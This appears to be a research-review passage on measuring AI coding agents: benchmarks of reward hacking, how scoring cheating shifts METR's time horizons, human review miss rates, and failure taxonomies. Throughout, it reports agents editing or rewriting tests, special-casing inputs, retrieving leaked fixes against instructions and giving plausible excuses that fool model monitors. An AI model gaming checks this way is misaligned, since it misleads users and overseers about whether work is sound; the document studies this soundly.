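### Tests that correct code must fail

It is often hard to tell from a patch which of these happened. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by altering tests so that they contradict the task. One task asks for a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by a given number and have as many even digits as odd ones. For the range 10 to 20 and the divisor 3, the correct count is two (12 and 18), but the altered test requires three. A correct function fails this test, so any pass means that the agent has departed from the specification.

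Zhong and colleagues altered the tests for 103 short programming problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They made two versions of each, one with a single wrong expected value and one with two contradictory checks. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any altered test that still passed with the reference patch or with no patch. The agents could read and edit the tests but were told to leave them alone, follow the specification, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so the ideal score was zero.

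OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 54% of those with contradictory checks. It passed only 2.9% of the short problems with one wrong value. Claude models mostly edited the tests despite the instruction, while GPT-5 and its predecessor o3 used a wider mix of methods, including special-casing.

### Rates for current models

In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran ImpossibleBench on four models newer than GPT-5: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Each exploited between 78% and 100% of the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, another benchmark of the same behaviour, the same models showed it at most 2% of the time.

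These results differ so much that a cheating rate means little without a description of how the study was designed. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, recommends that reports state what counts as one case, whether the agent could inspect the tests, how many runs there were, who decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued once the loophole was closed.

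Roth and colleagues' own benchmark does not need a judge. They added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests to each of 89 command-line tasks, and software recorded whether the agent opened those files. Each model attempted the tasks under five sets of instructions.

| Share of runs that accessed the files | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Warning about a leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
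|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

These rates cover only the planted files, so they miss any agent that found some other shortcut. With the general warning in place, access was more common on harder tasks, but half of the first accesses came in the first quarter of the run, so it often wasn't a last resort.

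*CheatBench*, by Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) at the Center for AI Safety, tests the newest models. In its software tasks, the model can find the existing fix, and a task counts against the model if it looked for that fix in any attempt. The share of tasks counted against the model was 0% for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol, 50% for Muse Spark 1.3, 53% for Kimi K3 and 68% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. But GPT-6 Sol averaged 72% across all ten kinds of task in the benchmark, most of them unrelated to software. Its 0% on the software tasks may reflect training against this well-known shortcut more than a general disposition to work honestly.

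In *Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a team at NVIDIA had three language models read the records of agents' runs on two benchmarks and vote on whether each run involved a shortcut. With ordinary instructions, the agents attempted shortcuts in 55% to 91% of runs. The most affected model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, passed 89.6% of its runs on SWE-bench Multilingual with internet access, and in 72.1% of all runs it both passed and benefited from a shortcut. When the team told it to work independently, the share of runs in which it did both fell to 5.7%, but its pass rate fell only to 76.9%. So shortcuts featured in most of its passes but added only about 13 points to its score, presumably because it could have solved most of those tasks anyway.

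*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's audit from Cursor, which sells a coding agent, found that 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the fix. The model may have been able to solve some of those tasks without retrieving the fix, although its score did drop sharply when Cursor closed off access.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the meaning of a pass rate

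For some measurements, the choice of how to score cheating can matter more than anything else. METR (2026) encountered this when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June using a measure called the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that the model attempts over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and METR calculates the length of task the model can complete half the time.

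METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent program. It then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

- Counting the cheating runs as failures, which is METR's normal practice, gives about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
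- Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

The way evaluators count cheating can change a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, solves 40 honestly, cheats on 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (40 out of 70) if the cheating runs are discarded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are therefore beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two.

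Each figure also measures something different. The strict one estimates how long a task the model can complete within the rules. It may be too low, since the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. Discarding the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when honest work is failing. Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 270-hour figure measures how well the model can obtain a pass by any means. All three depend on METR having caught the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as a success in each of them.

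METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. The strict figure is the most relevant for someone deciding whether to give an agent a long task, but even its interval runs from less than a working day to a full working week.

### Cheating or a misunderstood instruction?

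Some of these cases may be due more to the instructions than to the model. If a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, finding and applying an existing fix is sensible. It is cheating only if the task calls for independent work, and a benchmark's instructions don't always make that clear. Phan and colleagues raise a related objection to impossible tests, which is that an agent that sees an obvious contradiction may conclude that the test is broken and repair it, sometimes openly.

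Roth and colleagues' design has a similar weakness. They describe the note in the planted folder as a sign that agents should not explore the folder, but the note only explains what the files are for and doesn't forbid reading them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read a test file containing the solution, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the task without it. The benchmark counts that run as a hack. The figures in the "no warning" column therefore probably include a fair amount of behaviour that a user wouldn't mind.

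Task wording can greatly affect how often agents cheat. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence in a chess task so that it asked agents to demonstrate their ability against other players rather than beat the best chess algorithms, and cheating fell sharply. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect the rates it observes.

Ambiguity can't explain every case. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the planted files in 16.3% of runs after being explicitly told not to read the folder. In a protein-design task from *CheatBench*, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submission, then opened it in the next step. GPT-5 passed 54% of the contradictory SWE-bench tasks even though its instructions covered such contradictions.

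Whether the agent meant to cheat affects what to fix, since better instructions can correct a misunderstanding but may not change a trained habit. Gui argues that the cause is habit, because nearly every model tested looked for a leaked answer even in an environment where none could leak, mostly on the hardest of the 20 tasks. However, Gui didn't train any models to test this explanation, and the study counts some actions as looking for answers that a programmer might take for ordinary reasons, such as listing installed software. Intent matters less when judging a patch, because code that works only on the tested inputs is faulty whatever the agent intended.

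### What the counter-measures achieve

Hiding the tests reduced passes on ImpossibleBench to nearly zero. But it also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, because agents use tests to check and correct their work. Somebody also has to write the hidden tests and keep them out of the agent's reach, which is easier for benchmark designers than for a programmer whose project has a single shared test suite.

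Making the test files read-only is a compromise that still lets agents run the tests. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only access restored performance on the honest tasks. They also reversed any changes to the tests before scoring. The approach worked best on Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. However, an agent that can read a test can still write code that special-cases its inputs.

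Closing other routes to the answer helps too. Thaman's changes to the test environment cut shortcuts by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, without reducing task success. That implies a fall from about 6.5% of runs to 0.8%. In Ludwig and colleagues' tests, removing internet access cut Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's rate of successful shortcuts from 79% to 34%, but the model still attempted them in about 90% of runs. Changes to the environment cannot stop a model from reproducing a fix it remembers from training.

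Clearer instructions take little effort to write and can greatly reduce cheating. On ImpossibleBench's short problems with contradictory checks, telling GPT-5 to stop and report flawed tests lowered its cheating rate from 92% to 1%. On the SWE-bench tasks, a similar change lowered it only from 66% to 54%. Ludwig and colleagues' instruction to work independently reduced attempted shortcuts from 55–91% of runs to 1–14%. The results in the table above suggest that this approach is limited, because the most effective instructions name the files to avoid, and an operator who doesn't know about a loophole can give only the general warning.

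An agent also needs an acceptable option when it can't pass the tests honestly. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Letting agents resubmit after seeing which tests had failed raised the average pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%.

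Finally, a person or a model can read the trajectory. Human annotators agreed with Ludwig and colleagues' panel of models on 87.8% of runs about whether the agent had attempted a shortcut, and on 82.3% about whether one had succeeded. Zhong and colleagues could test detection more strictly, because every pass on an impossible task was a known violation. Two Claude models caught 86–89% of the violations on short problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks.

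In one Django task, the agent had to stop using two outdated setting names, but the altered test required the old name to take priority over the new one. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and explained it as backward compatibility. Claude Opus 4, reading the record, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the agent had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

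## What human reviewers catch and what they cost

Human reviewers can object to problems that no test checks for, such as code that works today but that nobody else will be able to maintain. They can also miss a fault, or reject sound work because they would have written it differently. These errors are harder to measure than a test suite's because every verdict takes a person's working time and two reviewers may disagree about the same patch.

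### Maintainers judge patches that passed

METR's March 2026 study, the source of the earlier figure of one false alarm in 27 issues, compares unit tests and human review on the same patches. METR recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects: two from scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest.

They reviewed 296 patches from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the hidden tests, and the other 31 were the failing patches in the side check. A maintainer accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had got towards something they would merge.

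METR mixed in 47 of the human reference patches without telling the maintainers where any patch came from. The maintainers accepted 68% of these human patches, the rate mentioned earlier. A model is unlikely to do better than that, so METR reports each model's acceptance rate as a percentage of the human rate.

Suppose a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and the maintainers would merge its patch on 34%. The raw gap is 26 percentage points. Normalising divides each rate by the rate for the reference patches. The merge rate rises to 50% (34 divided by 0.68), while the test score stays at 60% because every reference patch passes the tests. The normalised gap is therefore 10 points.

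Across the five models, the test pass rate exceeded the maintainers' merge rate by an average of 34.9 points (24.2 normalised). These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% (33% normalised). The maintainers therefore accepted roughly 40% of the patches that passed (58% normalised).

The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. A single maintainer judged all the pytest patches, so the difference may have as much to do with that person as with the project.

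### What the maintainers objected to

The maintainers sorted their objections into three main kinds. Some patches did not resolve the issue or contained bugs. Others resolved it but broke code elsewhere in the project. The rest worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

A fair number of patches passed the tests without resolving the issue, which means the tests missed a failure they were supposed to catch. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised in its report on the study that many rejections were due to basic functional errors and not only to style. An agent that misreads an issue can still satisfy the contributor's few checks, and a patch can break code that isn't covered by the test files SWE-bench runs. Poor code quality isn't the same kind of miss, because the tests were never meant to detect it.

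The mix of objections changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more functional faults among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 barely raised the share of patches that maintainers would merge, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly in quality, and GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Claude models.

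Reviewers of human-written code also spend most of their effort on quality. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which only about 15% of the changes from code review affected what the program does. Most of the others made the code easier to read or maintain.

### How far the result reaches

METR argues that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean an agent can resolve 60% of real issues to a maintainer's satisfaction. It doesn't claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models, or that the models are incapable of writing patches that maintainers would merge. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises, and better instructions might fix many of the quality problems.

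The reviews also differed somewhat from real ones. Continuous integration, which normally runs a project's tests and linters on every proposed change, didn't work on the old versions of the code. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader and asked them not to object to missing tests, which favoured the agents. But maintainers might have recognised some of the reference patches, which were already part of the project. If that made them more lenient, the 68% is too high and the normalised gap is too wide.

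The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the study doesn't show what share of patches from today's much higher-scoring models a maintainer would merge. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but counting only the leading models shrinks the difference to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error. METR considers this evidence weak.

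An earlier comparison used harder tasks. In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. One task was to write a function that slices text without cutting an emoji in half. The human solutions took 1.3 hours on average and changed over 500 lines, compared with about 17 lines in the later study. The agent passed the human contributors' tests in 38% of its runs.

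METR staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and found none fit to merge as it stood. Of the four that had passed the tests, one still had a fault in its core function, all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original contributor spent on the whole task. These estimates are rough and based on a few cases. The reviewers weren't maintainers, and both projects hold contributors to higher standards than most software has to meet.

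Repair work of this kind may help explain why AI tools slowed experienced developers down in a trial METR ran in early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that newer models now seem to speed developers up considerably, although the trial had become unreliable because some developers refused to take part or kept certain work out of it.

### Noise in the verdicts

The maintainers rejected 15 of the 47 reference patches, all of which their own projects had once accepted. If all 47 were sound, the false-alarm rate $f$ for this kind of review is 32%. But the rejections were mostly about finishing touches. The maintainers rated the reference patches 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, and rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way. Some of the rejections may also be correct by current standards, since standards can change over the years.

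With a sample of only 47, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The normalised gap would be about 15 points at 54% and about 29 at 80%. There is a gap either way, but its size is much less certain than the figure of 24.2 suggests. The study also doesn't measure how often two maintainers would disagree about the same patch, because each patch went to only one maintainer, even in scikit-learn, which had two.

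Normalising corrects for false alarms but not for misses. The share of patches that reviewers accept is the denominator of the earlier formula:

$$s(1-f) + (1-s)m$$

Dividing the acceptance rate by $1-f$ gives the share of sound patches, $s$, only if the miss rate $m$ is zero. If reviewers accept 10% of faulty patches, a 39% acceptance rate among patches that passed the tests means that 51% of those patches are sound, rather than the 58% calculated with $m=0$. METR didn't give reviewers any patches it knew were faulty, so $m$ can't be estimated from its data.

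### How many planted faults people find

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a coding agent's code. They asked 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six short programming tasks with the agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it failed the checks that participants had to pass before submitting. In the remaining third, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

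The participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, so $m$, the share they didn't fix, was 61%. They fixed 75% of the defects in a billing function but only 8% in the hardest task. In 34 of the 43 cases where they handed in defective code, they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the defect once they had seen it. Self-described beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

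Seeing the agent fail may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks were not equally hard. If the pattern holds more generally, human review will work less well for good agents, because their faulty patches come after long runs of sound ones.

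Professional maintainers would probably do better than these participants, most of whom called themselves intermediate. But the participants had some advantages, such as a written list of requirements and only one function to check at a time.

The silent defects had all passed a set of checks, so the 61% is reviewers' miss rate on faults that testing did not catch. SWE-ABS's cautious estimate was that SWE-bench's tests accept about 30% of faulty patches. If reviewers missed 61% of those, about 18% of all faulty patches would get past both tests and review. The two figures come from very different code and people, so the 18% only illustrates how the errors combine.

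There is less evidence on professionals. Khojah and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners, who averaged seven years of experience, as they reviewed human-written code that was sometimes labelled as AI-written. The label made them look at the code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex parts, but they didn't scan it more closely. The researchers had planted faults in the code but didn't record who found them, so we don't know whether the extra time helped. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested 29 developers on code with planted problems and found that starting from a ChatGPT review helped them find more low-severity problems but not more serious ones.

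*SWE-chat* (2026), which collects real sessions with coding agents, reports that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that users typically find errors only when they inspect the output. Agents such as Claude Code asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns.

### Twice as many patches per reviewer

In all of these experiments, somebody was guaranteed to look at the code. At work, whether anyone does depends on how much there is to review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

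The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The researchers' main estimate is that AI accounts for a 1.46-fold increase. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company had AI models do much of the extra reviewing.

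| Share of pull requests that received | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People were still doing more reviewing than before, even though the percentages fell. If the starting shares hold for early 2025, the number of pull requests with a written human comment grew by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

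He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with other work by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, but went through the same number of review rounds. The result on rounds conflicts with an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

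In open-source projects, by contrast, agents' pull requests merge faster on average than human ones, according to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026). This may be partly because the tasks are simpler and partly because many agent pull requests get no review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Other AI agents were the only reviewers for more than half of the rest, so only about 16% of the total had any recorded human review. The true share is probably higher, because a maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment.

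*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked public AI projects from 224 organisations and found that human review became less common for pull requests both with and without signs of AI use. Reviewers also left fewer comments per thousand lines. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers said they often worried that relying on AI would make reviews shallower. Respondents had found ways to cope with the other serious problems of using AI in review, but not with this one.

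### What flat merge and revert rates can show

As the company cut back on human review, its merge rate drifted only from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since less review should let more faults through if reviewers catch many of them.

That seems right, because some faults show up no matter who reviewed the code. If agents had started breaking the product regularly, customers would have complained and engineers would have reverted the changes.

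Merge and revert rates are much less informative about faults that nobody notices quickly. The merge rate records reviewers' decisions, so a steady rate means little about code quality once they approve more changes without comment. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. The revert rate can therefore stay at 2% while the share of faulty changes rises from 10% to 15%, if the team goes from reverting a fifth of the faulty changes to reverting two in 15.

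By April 2026, bug fixes per developer at the company had grown 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests in general, which could point to a problem. He and his colleagues had no access to the company's bug reports, so they can't tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced. They found no sign that developers were especially likely to open a bug fix in the two weeks after merging AI-written code, but they checked whole repositories, not the particular files that had changed.

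It is also possible that little went wrong because human review hadn't been preventing many functional faults, or because the automated reviewers caught them instead. If most review comments concern readability and structure, losing them would make code slower and riskier to change over a period of years. Neither rate measures that effect, and the study covers only about ten months after the mandate.

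### Work that has no tests

Companies also want agents to do research and other work that produces an argument, and no test suite can check whether an argument is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used experts to detect failures. They took the central questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character.

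For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and graphics processors for its experiments. An author of the original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The papers scored 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6.

The agents did well on most of what a test could have checked. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty machines and wrote code that reproduced their results, though both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which a short script would have caught. The authors objected to the choice of experiments and the conclusions. In the paper on changed data, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called this "a huge leap". To see the error, a reviewer has to know something about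 what else the agent could have tried.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Either could have made them harsher. They also co-wrote the study, and some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The study had no equivalent of METR's 47 human patches, so we can't tell how these graders would have scored a good human paper under the same conditions. Still, neither score was borderline, and the criticisms were specific. With only two papers, the study is weak evidence of how often agents fail at research in general.

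Sending the papers to anonymous conference reviewers would have removed some of the bias but added noise. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Both figures can be true because the committees agree on rejecting most papers. If each accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they agree on only half of those, they disagree on about 25. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that got in.

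Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because a careful review takes an expert days. The experts in their study had already spent months on the same question, so they nearly had a reference answer. A reviewer judging an agent's paper on a question that nobody has worked on yet would not have that preparation.

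## Reading the record of a run to find out why it failed

A failed test shows that a patch is wrong, but not why. To learn why, somebody has to read the run's trajectory and find where the agent went wrong. Researchers have done this for thousands of runs, mostly by the same procedure. They collect runs that failed a test suite, define a set of categories, assign each run to one by hand or with a language model, and check how often two labellers agree.

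People who build agents use the causes of failure found in a run's record to decide what to improve. A failure detector could also, in principle, spot such a cause in the record and raise an alarm before any test runs.

### SWE-agent's nine categories

Yang and colleagues applied this procedure to 248 runs in which SWE-agent failed to resolve a task from SWE-bench Lite, and sorted the failures into nine categories. Three cover the search, where the agent could not reproduce the bug, never opened the right file, or opened it without finding the place to edit. Two cover the solution, which was either incorrect or so specific that it handled only the case in the issue. The remaining four are getting stuck in a loop of malformed edits, running out of budget, giving up too early, and "other".

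GPT-4o labeled each run using its trajectory, the agent's patch and the reference patch. It put 52.0% of the runs in the two solution categories and 23.4% in the edit-loop category. Those loops began when the linter rejected an edit and the agent couldn't write a valid replacement. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but the chance fell to 57.2% after one rejection.

Yang and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels by labelling 15 runs themselves. GPT-4o agreed with them on 13 of the 15, or 87%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 98%. Wrong solutions would still be the most common problem even if a fair number of the labels were wrong, but the shares are less precise than their decimals suggest.

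The edit loops were also largely a 2024 problem. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two models that ran in SWE-agent on the same Django bug. GPT-4 produced 28 syntax errors in 36 steps and failed, while Claude 4 Sonnet fixed the bug with a single edit.

Raw agreement can also make labels look more reliable than they are. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives an example in which two graders judge 100 pieces of work. Both pass 85, both fail 5, and they disagree about the other 10, so they agree on 90%. But each grader passes 90 of the 100, and two graders who handed out passes at random at that rate would already agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

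$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers conventionally look for at least 0.6.

### A taxonomy made by hand

*An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used human labellers. It covered three tools on SWE-bench Verified, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenHands and Anthropic's Tools + Claude are agents, while Agentless follows a fixed sequence of stages instead of choosing its next step.

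Two doctoral students first read 50 OpenHands runs and grouped the problems they saw into nine draft categories, which took about 100 person-hours. Four annotators then examined 150 issues that at least one tool had failed to resolve. Two of them independently coded each case, marking the failure modes, the step where the critical failure emerged, and its cause. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.72 and 0.77. This stage took about 620 person-hours, or roughly four hours per issue, which explains why others use a model to do this work.

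The result is a taxonomy of 25 failure types in three phases. An example from each phase gives a sense of it:

- Finding the fault. A program crashed in one file of the mathematics library sympy, and the tool added error handling there. The real fault was in another file, which had passed the crashing function an empty list of values.
- Repairing it. In a Django task, two features conflicted and caused an error. The tool wrapped the offending line in code that catches every error and ignores it. Liu and colleagues call this evasive repair.
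- Testing and revising. In another Django task, the agent's patch failed the agent's own test, so it rewrote the test and argued that the new version was closer to real usage.

Agentless had trouble finding the fault in 51.3% of the issues it failed. The two agents went wrong more often while testing and revising, in about half of their failed issues. For OpenHands, the share of failures in that phase rose from 27% on easy tasks to 64% on hard ones.

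Liu and colleagues attribute about 65% of failures to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the environment. The first category explains little, since almost any wrong patch from a language model could be attributed to flawed reasoning. Their list of more detailed failure types is more useful. They gave it to a second agent, which advised the first while it worked, and the pair solved 24 of 108 issues that OpenHands had failed to solve. Some of that may be luck, because they don't report how many OpenHands would have solved by trying again. When Yang and colleagues gave SWE-agent a second attempt, it solved about 7% of the tasks it hadn't yet solved, which would be 7 or 8 of the 108.

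### Explaining a failure that may not be one

All these studies use test results to decide which runs failed. If the tests reject a correct patch, the annotators will look for a mistake in a run that may not contain one, and they will probably label something as a mistake anyway.

Mehtiyev and Assunção's study shows how hard it can be to tell why a run failed. They analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these tasks, 55 were not solved by any agent. Twelve of the 55 needed no more than ten changes in a single file, and human annotators had estimated that each would take a programmer less than an hour.

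For each of the 12 tasks, the researchers compared the patch from one of the best agents with the reference patch. The agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10. The researchers concluded that in 10 of the 12 tasks the agent had misjudged where in the program's structure the fix belonged or how broad it should be.

One of these tasks concerns the plotting library Matplotlib, which doubles a figure's resolution on some high-density screens. When a user saves the figure, Matplotlib stores the doubled value, so each cycle of saving and loading doubles it again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The three-line reference patch restores the original value before saving. The agent instead edited four files of display code to prevent the doubling altogether.

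That looks like a real mistake, but the explanation may not hold for all 12 tasks. OpenAI's auditors often found serious flaws in the sort of task that every agent fails. In one of the 12, Mehtiyev and Assunção describe the gap as one between the issue's own suggested fix and a redesign, so the issue may not have given the agent enough information. The 12 tasks also averaged 2.42 fail-to-pass tests, compared with 1.24 for similar tasks that every agent solved. More tests could mean that a task is harder, or that its tests are more likely to require something the issue doesn't mention.

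Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 40 of the 55 that all 19 agents failed. It may have done so by reasoning better or by remembering the projects' history.

### Three moments in a failed run

A single label for the whole run also leaves out when things went wrong, which determines whether anyone could have stepped in. Zhao, Li and colleagues studied this in *Failure as a Process* (2026) using Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks whose tests check only the final state of the system. They combined seven models with three agent programs and kept the 89 tasks with complete results. Of the 1,794 usable runs, 610 passed and 1,184 failed.

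Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then read each failed run and decided the final labels. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.83 for the causes and at least 0.94 for the timing. Both annotators started from the same draft, however, so they may have agreed more than they would have without it.

They marked three moments in each failed run:

- The decisive error, $t_{\text{err}}$, is the mistake that determined the eventual failure. The median was step 7.
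- Lock-in, $t_{\text{lock}}$, is the point after which the agent never got back on course. The median was around step 12.
- The first observable sign, $t_{\text{obs}}$, is the first output that shows something is wrong. The median was around step 16, among runs that had such a sign.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the decisive error typically came about a quarter of the way through. Lock-in is a judgement made in hindsight. Zhao and colleagues report seeing no recovery after that point, but they do not claim that recovery was impossible.

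The median steps for the decisive error and lock-in are five apart, but the median gap between them within a run is only one step. To see how both can be true, suppose three runs have their decisive errors at steps 1, 7 and 13 and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 14. The medians are 7 and 12, but the gaps are 11, 1 and 1, so the median gap is 1. In the data, 39.1% of failed runs locked in at the same step as the decisive error, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. There is therefore almost no time to intervene in a typical failed run, though there is plenty in a sizeable minority.

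In one GPT-5 run, a failure stayed hidden for a long time. The task was to build a website inside an existing Git repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks.

1. At step 2, the agent runs a command that searches for the repository and moves into it. The command prints nothing, and the agent assumes that it worked. In fact the agent is still in the folder where it started. This is the decisive error.
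2. At step 6, the agent asks Git to set up a branch and again sees no output. It starts building the site in the wrong folder, and the run locks in.
3. From step 7 to step 22, it writes every page of the site. None of these steps produces an error.
4. At step 23, it tells Git to record the new files, and Git replies that this is not a repository. This is the first observable sign, 17 steps after lock-in.

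The move probably failed silently because of how the agent wrote the command. If the search finds nothing, the command defaults to the current folder, and moving there is valid and prints no message. Checking the folder's name at step 3 would have revealed the problem.

### Wrong beliefs and invented results

Zhao and colleagues classify 57.9% of decisive errors as epistemic, meaning that the information needed to avoid the mistake was available but the agent ignored, forgot or misread it. The largest group of these, 30.7% of all decisive errors, are false premises like the one in the Git run. Another 14.9% are stated task requirements that the agent neglected. Competence errors, mostly missing knowledge, make up 32.8%, and the environment causes 9.4%. The epistemic share ranged from 44% to 80% across the 21 combinations of model and agent program.

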